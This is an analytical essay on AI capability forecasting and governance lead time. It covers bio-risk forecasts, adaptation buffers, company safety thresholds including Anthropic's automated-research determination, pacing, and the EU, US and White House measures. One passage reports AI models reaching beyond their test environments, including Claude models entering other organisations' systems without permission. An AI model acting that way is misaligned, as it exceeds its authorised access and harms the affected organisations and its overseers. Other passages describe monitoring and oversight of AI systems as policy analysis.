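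Irei (2026) later asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, had temporarily limited access to their sites. Mass activity began soon after the fixes appeared, but by 26 October the only confirmed successes were against a researcher's decoy servers. Under the cost-loss rule, whether a precaution is justified depends on the probability of an attack beforehand, not on whether one came. A short restriction does little harm compared with losing control of a server, so even a modest probability could justify it. Attackers may also have achieved little because so many people installed the fixes quickly. But operators who remember October as a false alarm may respond more slowly next time.

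### A biological-risk forecast that was years late

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how a bad capability forecast can use up lead time. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused biological catastrophe was in a given year. It then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various levels of capability, and if governments and AI companies introduced safeguards. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* gives the median answers for a catastrophe that causes more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage:

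| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI capability | 0.3% a year | 0.38% a year |
| AI matches a top team of experts on a virology test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI gives non-experts substantial practical help | 2.3% | 3% |

The virology test in the second row consists of questions about solving problems that come up in laboratory work. Most of the experts, who answered between December 2024 and February 2025, expected AI to match a top team after 2030. By April, tests had shown that OpenAI's o3 was already at that level. o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A government that had relied on the experts' forecast would have planned for at least five years of lead time when it had only a few months, or none.

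Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that their estimate of the annual risk should have risen from 0.3% to 1.5% as soon as the test results came out. But an expert who thought that only a model from the 2030s could pass the test was probably imagining one with many other abilities that o3 lacked. Answering questions about laboratory work is also much easier than helping someone do it. The 1.5% forecast may therefore have been too high for o3, even if it was reasonable for the model the expert had in mind.

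The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. With compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger controls on AI models, their median estimate of the annual probability of a catastrophe fell from 1.5% to about 0.4%, close to the starting level. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, cutting that probability by 1.1 percentage points is worth $11 billion a year. The superforecasters thought the capability raised the risk by only 0.32 points, so by their estimate removing the whole increase would be worth $3.2 billion a year. Both figures leave out most of the value of the lives saved, and either could justify a large programme.

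Nobody can check these probabilities the way people check benchmark forecasts. The chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe is 86% if the true risk is 1.5% a year, and about 97% if it is 0.3%. The estimated effect of the safeguards is also a forecast, and controls on AI models do little once people can download equally capable ones. Forecasting AI Futures estimated that openly available models could probably already give experts useful help.

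DNA screening doesn't depend on who controls the AI, so it would still work after open-weight models caught up. But the Center for AI Safety reported in June 2026, more than a year after the o3 results, that the heads of AI companies were still signing an open letter calling for it. In this case preparation had taken longer than the lead time, although experts had agreed on much of what to do.

### Adaptation buffers

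In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes a strategy centred on using lead time. She starts from the fact that the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability falls quickly. A government can keep track of the few developers at the frontier, because training the best model takes more and more computing power. But it can't keep track of everyone with a model good enough to help with a particular attack, because such a model gets cheaper to build and run until it fits on a home computer. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for a capability that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a high-end gaming chip. Epoch AI found in 2025 that it took a year or less.

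Trying to keep such a capability from everyone forever would therefore require increasing surveillance and become less effective over time. Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could train the operators of power and water systems, build new defensive tools into common software, stockpile protective equipment and improve the detection of disease outbreaks. Many of these measures don't involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a related argument that adaptation should complement controls on AI models, and defined resilience as the capacity to adapt.

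A society can lengthen the buffer at either end. Modest restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models closed for a time, delay widespread access to a capability. Better forecasts and tests let people start building defences earlier. Toner thought that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, since OpenAI had said that its models were close to that point. Unlike restrictions, forecasting takes nothing away from legitimate users, but it only helps if someone acts on the result.

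The buffer may be too short. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, defenders can't rebuild the security of hospitals and water companies in that time. Theft could remove the buffer, because a thief who copies an unreleased model has its capabilities before the public has been warned. Competitors can also learn from a model's answers without stealing the model. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. If such methods work, they shorten the lag for everyone who benefits from the copy.

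Together, these routes give attackers a higher chance of early access than any one of them does alone. If open-weight release, theft and a lasting jailbreak each have an independent 20% chance of giving attackers a capability within six months, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A planner who considers only the open-weight lag would estimate 20%.

Toner accepts much of this, including that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer, and that several new threats could arrive within a few years of one another. Toner still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than trying to stop the spread, but limits the argument to misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control. The short lag supports Toner's case against permanent restrictions, because the quick spread of capabilities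 that shortens the buffer would also make restrictions fail. It also means that defensive work that takes years, such as replacing old software in hospitals, has to start based on a forecast, well before anyone can demonstrate the dangerous capability.

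## Safety thresholds triggered by expected capabilities

AI companies have started writing forecasts into their safety policies to give themselves time to prepare. These policies usually list capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. Some thresholds apply once tests show that a model can do something dangerous (an observed capability), and others apply once the company predicts that a model will soon be able to do it (an expected capability).

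Suppose a company will finish a model in June and needs six months to build safeguards for it. If the company waits for test results, it learns in June that it needs the safeguards and has to keep the model off the market until December. If a January forecast can trigger the threshold, the safeguards will be ready in July. The five extra months without safeguards matter even if the company is willing to delay the release, because someone could steal the finished model, and the company's own staff may already be relying on it.

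Thresholds based on expected capabilities cause more false alarms than thresholds based on test results. They are also harder for outsiders to check, because a forecast often depends on private data and judgement, while another laboratory can repeat a test. Companies can get some of the benefits of both by setting a warning level below the dangerous one and testing whether a model has reached it. Someone still has to forecast how much models will improve before the next test.

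### Compute buffers and testing intervals

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used a warning level of this kind. It measured the distance to a dangerous capability in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. The policy required Anthropic to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger the warning at one sixth of the effective compute expected to produce the dangerous capability.

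How much warning this gives depends on how fast effective compute grows. If a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, nobody will notice that it has passed the level until the next test. The guaranteed warning is therefore the time effective compute takes to grow through the buffer, minus the time between tests. The table uses growth rates of 9x and 81x a year, from an example in Anthropic's current policy.

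| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to grow sixfold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Guaranteed warning, tests every three months | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Guaranteed warning, tests every six months or after fourfold growth | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |

When progress is twice as fast, as in the right-hand column, the guaranteed warning with tests every three months falls by more than two thirds, because the time to cross the buffer halves while the time between tests stays the same. A company therefore needs a larger buffer to keep the same warning when progress speeds up, even if it also tests more often.

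Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 and began allowing six months of post-training improvements between full assessments. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because testing every three months had made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones, and because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to show how large a buffer should be. In place of the buffer, Anthropic required a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, along with informal estimates of how more scaling and research would change the model's results on the same tasks.

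This made the policy more flexible by replacing a fixed margin with a forecast, which can account for things a buffer ignores, such as a new training method that is about to make models much better at one skill. But the change also made it harder to tell whether Anthropic was following the policy well. Anyone with the test results could have checked whether the company had kept to a sixfold buffer, while no one can score an informal estimate that has no number or date.

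### A doubling that Anthropic observes or expects

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, has a threshold for automated research and development, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research. The threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation.

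Dramatic acceleration requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The new rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that acceleration will be even greater if the trend continues.

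The policy uses an example to explain a doubled rate. If training compute triples in a normal year and training methods also become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. A doubled rate means making two years of progress in one, so effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Doubling the factor from 9 to 18 would make the rate only about 1.3 times the normal one, because ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.3.

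If training compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the other 27-fold improvement, which equals three normal years of efficiency gains at threefold a year. The policy states that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, and the extra labour needed could be much greater than twofold (Cotra estimates a factor of ten).

The July revision also settled an ambiguous case. If other sources of progress decline and AI assistance exactly makes up for the loss, progress would be twice as fast as without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue at a steady pace instead of accelerating. The reasoning makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But under this rule, a company could also come to depend heavily on AI systems to do its research, with all the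 problems of supervising them, before crossing the threshold.

### From the August Risk Report to the November determination

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses its models against the thresholds. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic concluded in the August 2026 report that the pace of progress had not yet doubled, but said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than its models, though it believed the models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

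METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

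No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. At 1.97, effective compute in the policy's example would grow about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. The statistical uncertainty in the public evidence on Anthropic's rate of progress is many times larger than that difference. The public wording was literally accurate, but a reader would reasonably have assumed that the threshold was still some distance away.

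METR published its review on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who had worked on the question leaned towards thinking they had not.

By then Anthropic was revising the threshold discussion in its prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. It filed the original version on 26 October. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the relevant passage with later amendments and found these changes:

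| Filing | What it told investors about acceleration |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | Anthropic had already failed to identify one in time, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold |

The 10 November amendment based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic contrasted this with what it had observed from current models. It also removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

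A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and risks, had said that Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the system card was about one model, while the prospectus was about the company's rate of progress, including on unfinished models.

Cotra had already concluded on 6 November, from METR's report on Anthropic's research and the text of the policy, that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Cotra was an outsider using mostly public evidence, so a company with full access could reasonably have reached the same conclusion sooner. The wording changed from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days. A real doubling could hardly have begun in that time, so the change probably came from new analysis or a new decision about how to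 interpret the existing evidence.

### What the determination required

The threshold triggers a set of planned measures, most of them about security and oversight inside Anthropic. The company plans to complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will systematically test Claude's alignment, or whether the model's goals and behaviour are what its developers intended, under the same plans. Its own testers should become better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

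The policy does not require a pause at the threshold, but Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that meets the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. Because OpenAI and Google release models of similar strength, Anthropic would have trouble showing that it was far enough ahead for the first commitment to apply. The second commitment depends on information about competitors that Anthropic may never have.

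Anthropic also lists tougher measures that it thinks the whole industry should take. These include security strong enough to defeat the most capable attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, and safeguards that would prevent any malicious employee, including the chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe. But the company says it cannot commit to these measures alone, because if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones could set the pace. That is a serious argument, but it means that Anthropic's obligations once the threshold is met are much weaker than a reader of the recommendations might expect.

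The determination's effect on outside review is less clear. The policy requires a full review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic based its determination that it had met the threshold on what it expects from future models, and it does not consider its newest released model to have met it. On a literal reading, the compulsory review could wait until the company decides that a particular model qualifies. However, the planned measures at the threshold include external review of the Risk Reports, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent that can appoint most of the board, may request a review at any time.

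As Zinner notes, Anthropic also did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without those details, investors and the public can't check how accurate the forecast is, even though it was important enough to trigger Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that more reports would follow.

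### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tighter security when a model reached a high level of risk or OpenAI forecast that it would. The April 2025 version has two main capability levels. At the "High" level, a system needs adequate safeguards before release, and at the "Critical" level it needs them during development too.

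The April 2025 version defines the Critical level for AI research by a leading indicator and a lagging one. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The lagging indicator requires much more acceleration than Anthropic's doubling. No one can confirm it until the faster progress has lasted several months, so a company relying on it alone would start on its strongest safeguards very late.

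Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to show when a model might reach one before the next round of testing. The first version, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The February 2025 version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. This resembles Anthropic's threshold but uses a fixed baseline, which is easier to check. But the speed-up that reasoning models brought after 2024 could count toward the threshold despite having little to do with AI doing research.

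In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning alert threshold for cybersecurity, meaning a revised model might reach the critical level within months. The company said it had sped up its work on safeguards in response. The alert threshold is close to an expected-capability threshold, since the company did not think the current model was dangerous enough to need the full safeguards.

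Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to sort models into tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any they have now. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can use forecasts made jointly with other companies. They also have to explain their assumptions and how uncertain they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

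Unlike "observe or expect", these estimates could be scored for accuracy. If a company gives a 50% chance of reaching the next tier by June and an 80% chance by December, the EU's AI Office can compare its answers with what happens over several rounds. But the companies define their own tiers, so one could look well calibrated by setting them conveniently. The Code also lets companies send their frameworks to the AI Office without publishing them in full, so outside forecasters may never see the estimates. Although the estimates provide a usable warning, the Code does not specify how likely the next tier has to be before a company must start building the safeguards, so the company decides.

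### Safeguards without a confirmed capability

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections known as ASL-3. They included filters to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and better security against theft of the model. According to its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic had been able to rule out that earlier models crossed the threshold for these protections. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it added the protections without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

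A company that cannot rule out a capability does not necessarily expect it. Its tests may be too poor to settle the matter, in which case better tests might later show that the safeguards were unnecessary. But requiring proof of safety gives the company a reason to improve its tests, whereas it could avoid a rule that required proof of danger by testing less thoroughly. Requiring proof of safety is also easier to comply with when a company has prepared safeguards in advance, as Anthropic had. If the safeguards had been a year away, the same uncertainty would have forced Anthropic to choose between a long delay and releasing the model without them.

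The next month, OpenAI said in *Preparing for Future AI Capabilities in Biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level for biology, and described the safeguards it was building. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High. Respondents to AI Digest's survey had given this rise in OpenAI's rating only a 30% chance of happening that year.

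OpenAI's forecast appears to have come true within a month, but OpenAI chose the High rating as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the new system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI therefore judged its own forecast, using a standard of proof that it set itself. This matters little for planning, because the safeguards were ready when OpenAI decided to use them, but it means the case provides almost no evidence of how well OpenAI predicts dangerous capabilities.

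The biological protections also had a clearer purpose than the measures for automated research. Filters can refuse a request for help with a pathogen and leave most other uses alone, so users lose relatively little from a false alarm. But the company itself wants the speed it hopes to gain from automated research, and a strong enough safeguard would reduce that speed. Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reads the original prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. The success of the 2025 precautions is therefore weak evidence of how companies will behave at a threshold that is also a commercial goal.

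### How likely is "expected"?

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how probable a doubling has to be before the company "expects" it. If the company's best estimate of the acceleration is 1.97, and the uncertainty around it follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. The company would then have met the threshold if "expect" means "think there is a serious chance", but not if it means "think more likely than not".

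Under the cost-loss rule, a company should act on lower probabilities when safeguards are cheap and the harm they could prevent is large. Keeping better logs of what AI systems do inside the company would probably be worthwhile at a probability of 10%, let alone 46%. Halting a major training run costs far more and might need a higher probability, so a single threshold for a whole set of measures can't be right for both. Anthropic says in the policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards attached. That would be a better use of an uncertain forecast than arguing over whether a number is above or below two.

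As Anthropic approached its automated-research threshold, it also changed how it would judge that threshold, in April 2026 and again in July. It called the April changes mostly clarifications and said of the July ones that the start of dramatic self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize." Some rewriting was inevitable because nobody had needed to measure this before, and Anthropic published each change with an explanation. But a forecast can only be scored against a fixed definition, so if a company can redefine the event before the forecast date, outsiders should also ask for the result under the old definition.

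### Lagging indicators and private forecasts

Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators." For example, it can score a model on its capabilities index only after training the model, months after the research behind it. A threshold that required a clear trend across several models would therefore trigger long after research had sped up. This delay is the best argument for letting expectations count toward a threshold, and Anthropic's admission that it had already missed one acceleration strengthens that argument.

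Forecasting a capability doesn't help much if the forecast only extrapolates existing scores. A company needs leading indicators, which change before its finished models do. These could include the results of small training runs, the scores of unreleased models, or the share of research that AI systems carry out. METR asked for more of them in May, when it reviewed the February Risk Report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied partly on later evidence and found the report's own evidence inadequate. It also pointed out that the report's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do the research by itself. Anthropic was using leading indicators by August, and acceleration short of full automation became the basis of the November determination.

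The public can't see the most relevant forecasts. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's metrics, but METR says redactions kept it from sharing such forecasts. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out Anthropic's policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but repeated the company's argument that the details could help competitors. If that is true, publishing the details could bring forward the capabilities that the threshold is meant to prepare for.

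This is a good reason to withhold the methods behind a forecast, but a weaker one for withholding every number. A company could publish the probability that its acceleration will exceed a factor of two by a given date without describing how it trains its models. It could also give its forecasts to an outside evaluator, who would later report how accurate they were. Competitors could learn something even from a single figure, though much less than from the training data and experiments that Anthropic wants to protect. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by proposing to measure how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. These measurements of the present could help others make forecasts, but they don't show what Anthropic expects.

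### Companies judging themselves

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (McCandlish's role) make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the company justifies going ahead partly by saying that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic must show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, who can report suspected violations anonymously. In July it reduced this group from all staff with regular clearance, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Other staff still see a version with few redactions.

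Under these checks the company still makes the decision, and its incentives can distort that decision in both directions. Declaring a threshold met can bring costly obligations and attract regulators. But shortly before a share sale, telling investors that AI is dramatically speeding up the company's research may make the shares more attractive. US law makes companies liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, which makes the wording somewhat more credible but also encourages lawyers to list every possible risk. It is therefore hard to tell from the determination alone whether Anthropic was being unusually cautious.

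Outside reviewers can correct some of this. Under Anthropic's policy they must have no financial interest in the company, must see the report with almost no redactions, and may publicly criticise its conclusions. They also judge whether the public redactions were reasonable. METR's figure of 1.97 shows why such review is useful, since nobody outside Anthropic could have learned from the public report how close the private estimate was to two. But reviewers can't overrule the company, and Brinsa reports that METR thought readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

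Not every outside evaluation checks a threshold. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten working days before its September release to see how much the model might speed up AI research. It stressed that the work was not meant to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. A company could make such an evaluation sound like an independent finding of compliance, so readers need to know what the evaluators were asked to decide.

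Review also takes time. METR published its judgement about the models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic had by then made progress that would previously have taken more than seven months. The policy asks for comments within 30 days of the reviewer receiving a report, and Anthropic says it wants to move towards having reviews finished before its board considers the report. Evaluators inside the company could shorten the wait further because they would see evidence as it appeared, though they would still need permission to publish it.

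Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing a lot of alarming information in August that it didn't have to disclose. That is a reasonable defence of self-assessment as a starting point, because a company with no threshold would have given METR nothing to dispute. But when disclosure is voluntary, the company that publishes the most about its forecasts and mistakes will attract the most criticism, and competitors can avoid this by staying quiet. A legal duty to publish comparable estimates, similar to the EU Code but with public results, would remove much of the advantage of staying quiet.

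### Pacing

A company that expects a dangerous capability can also try to delay it through pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI. On 28 July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Amodei.

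In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not pace itself alone. A month later, the company took a first step with a set of voluntary actions, which Amodei (2026) presented in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* alongside proposals for legislation. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment, but continued smaller-scale research. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and the company's policy did not require it.

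Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The proposed laws would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit would need an agreed measure of progress, and OpenAI has suggested basing limits on perplexity. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its own pace had doubled, so considerable disagreement is likely when progress is close to any limit.

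In December, the AI Futures Project's median estimate was that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. The low figure makes sense because Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods while the large run waits, and other companies haven't stopped. If the same proportion held for longer delays, Anthropic would have to put off pretraining for about four years to postpone dangerous capabilities by three months. The proportion would probably rise in a long delay, as researchers ran out of useful small experiments, and it would be higher if all the leading companies stopped together.

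Two or three days make no difference to a defence that takes months to build. The six weeks may help Anthropic's own security team much more, because it can use all of them before the new model exists. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If such models arrived every two months, the newest would be unavailable for that work almost a quarter of the time. The wait directly slows the process that the automated-research threshold is about, though researchers could still use the previous model.

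The pause on releases works differently because it doesn't have to slow research. If a model could help attackers, keeping it from the public for three months gives defenders up to three more months of lead time, even if the company develops its successor on schedule. That benefit ends once a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The pause also doesn't address the risks from models Anthropic uses internally, which were the reason for the automated-research threshold.

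## How fast laws, organisations and economies change

Anthropic's executives could postpone a training run on their own authority, but governments usually take years to change what AI companies must do. Officials have to notice a problem, agree on a response, enact it, build the capacity to carry it out (staff, technical standards, qualified auditors) and then enforce it. These stages can overlap, but if a law is enacted before there are staff or standards to carry it out, the last two stages still remain.

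Different things slow each stage. A good capability forecast can help officials notice a problem sooner and may help them agree on what to do, but it won't help an agency that can't hire engineers.

### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Commission made the case for regulating AI in a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2023, and the EU published the law on 12 July 2024, almost four and a half years after the white paper.

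Writing the technical standards for the EU's AI Act has taken even longer than planned. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. Companies can show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the EU officially recognises. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still under development.

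The Commission therefore proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the high-risk duties. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators split the proposal from a larger package and fast-tracked it. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | Status in December 2026 |
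|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged | Applies |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | Applies, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Watermarking by generative systems already on the market | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
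| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed by 16 months |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Postponed by 12 months |

The last duties will apply more than seven years after the Commission proposed the law. The bans took effect on their original date partly because they needed less preparation, since a company can stop social scoring without a technical standard.

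The EU passed the Omnibus in about eight months, while the original Act took more than three years. Legislators had a fixed deadline, and missing it would have left companies with duties but no standards for meeting them. Postponing a duty also demands less of everyone than introducing one. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and mainly gave Brussels more time. But people whose job applications go through sorting software must wait another 16 months for protection.

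### Bills in the US Congress

The United States is still trying to agree on a federal response to AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but by mid-September none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senator Adam Schiff wrote that it was fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

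*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, which would give pacing a legal basis.

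Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If METR time horizons kept doubling every four to seven months, the leading models' time horizons would grow 6 to 23 times as long during that delay. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. But an earlier start might not bring earlier enforcement, because the regulator would still have to write standards and hire evaluators whom AI companies also want to employ. The EU had a similar problem with its high-risk rules, whose standards were not ready by the legal date. The draft partly addresses the delay by making emergency orders to halt a dangerous model available almost immediately after enactment.

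The 18 months are also unlikely to start soon. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text in November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse. If the next Congress enacted the SAFE AI Act at the end of 2027, most of its duties would begin in mid-2029.

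Some states have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, within a year of its introduction, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so the state didn't need a staff of model evaluators before it could take effect.

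### The White House accord

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

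Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it independently, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole arrangement.

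The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed some on 3 December with a task force that President Trump had announced on 4 October. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, three months after the signing. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027.

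The accord moved quickly because Congress didn't have to pass anything and no agency had to write the standards. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no set date for finishing any work. The commitment on board oversight is even weaker, since companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

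| Measure | Proposed | Main duties begin | Penalty for non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft published in late 2026 | 18 months after enactment | Civil penalties and blocked releases |
| California's frontier AI law | January 2025 | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
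| White House accord | September 2026 | December 2026 and January 2027 | None |

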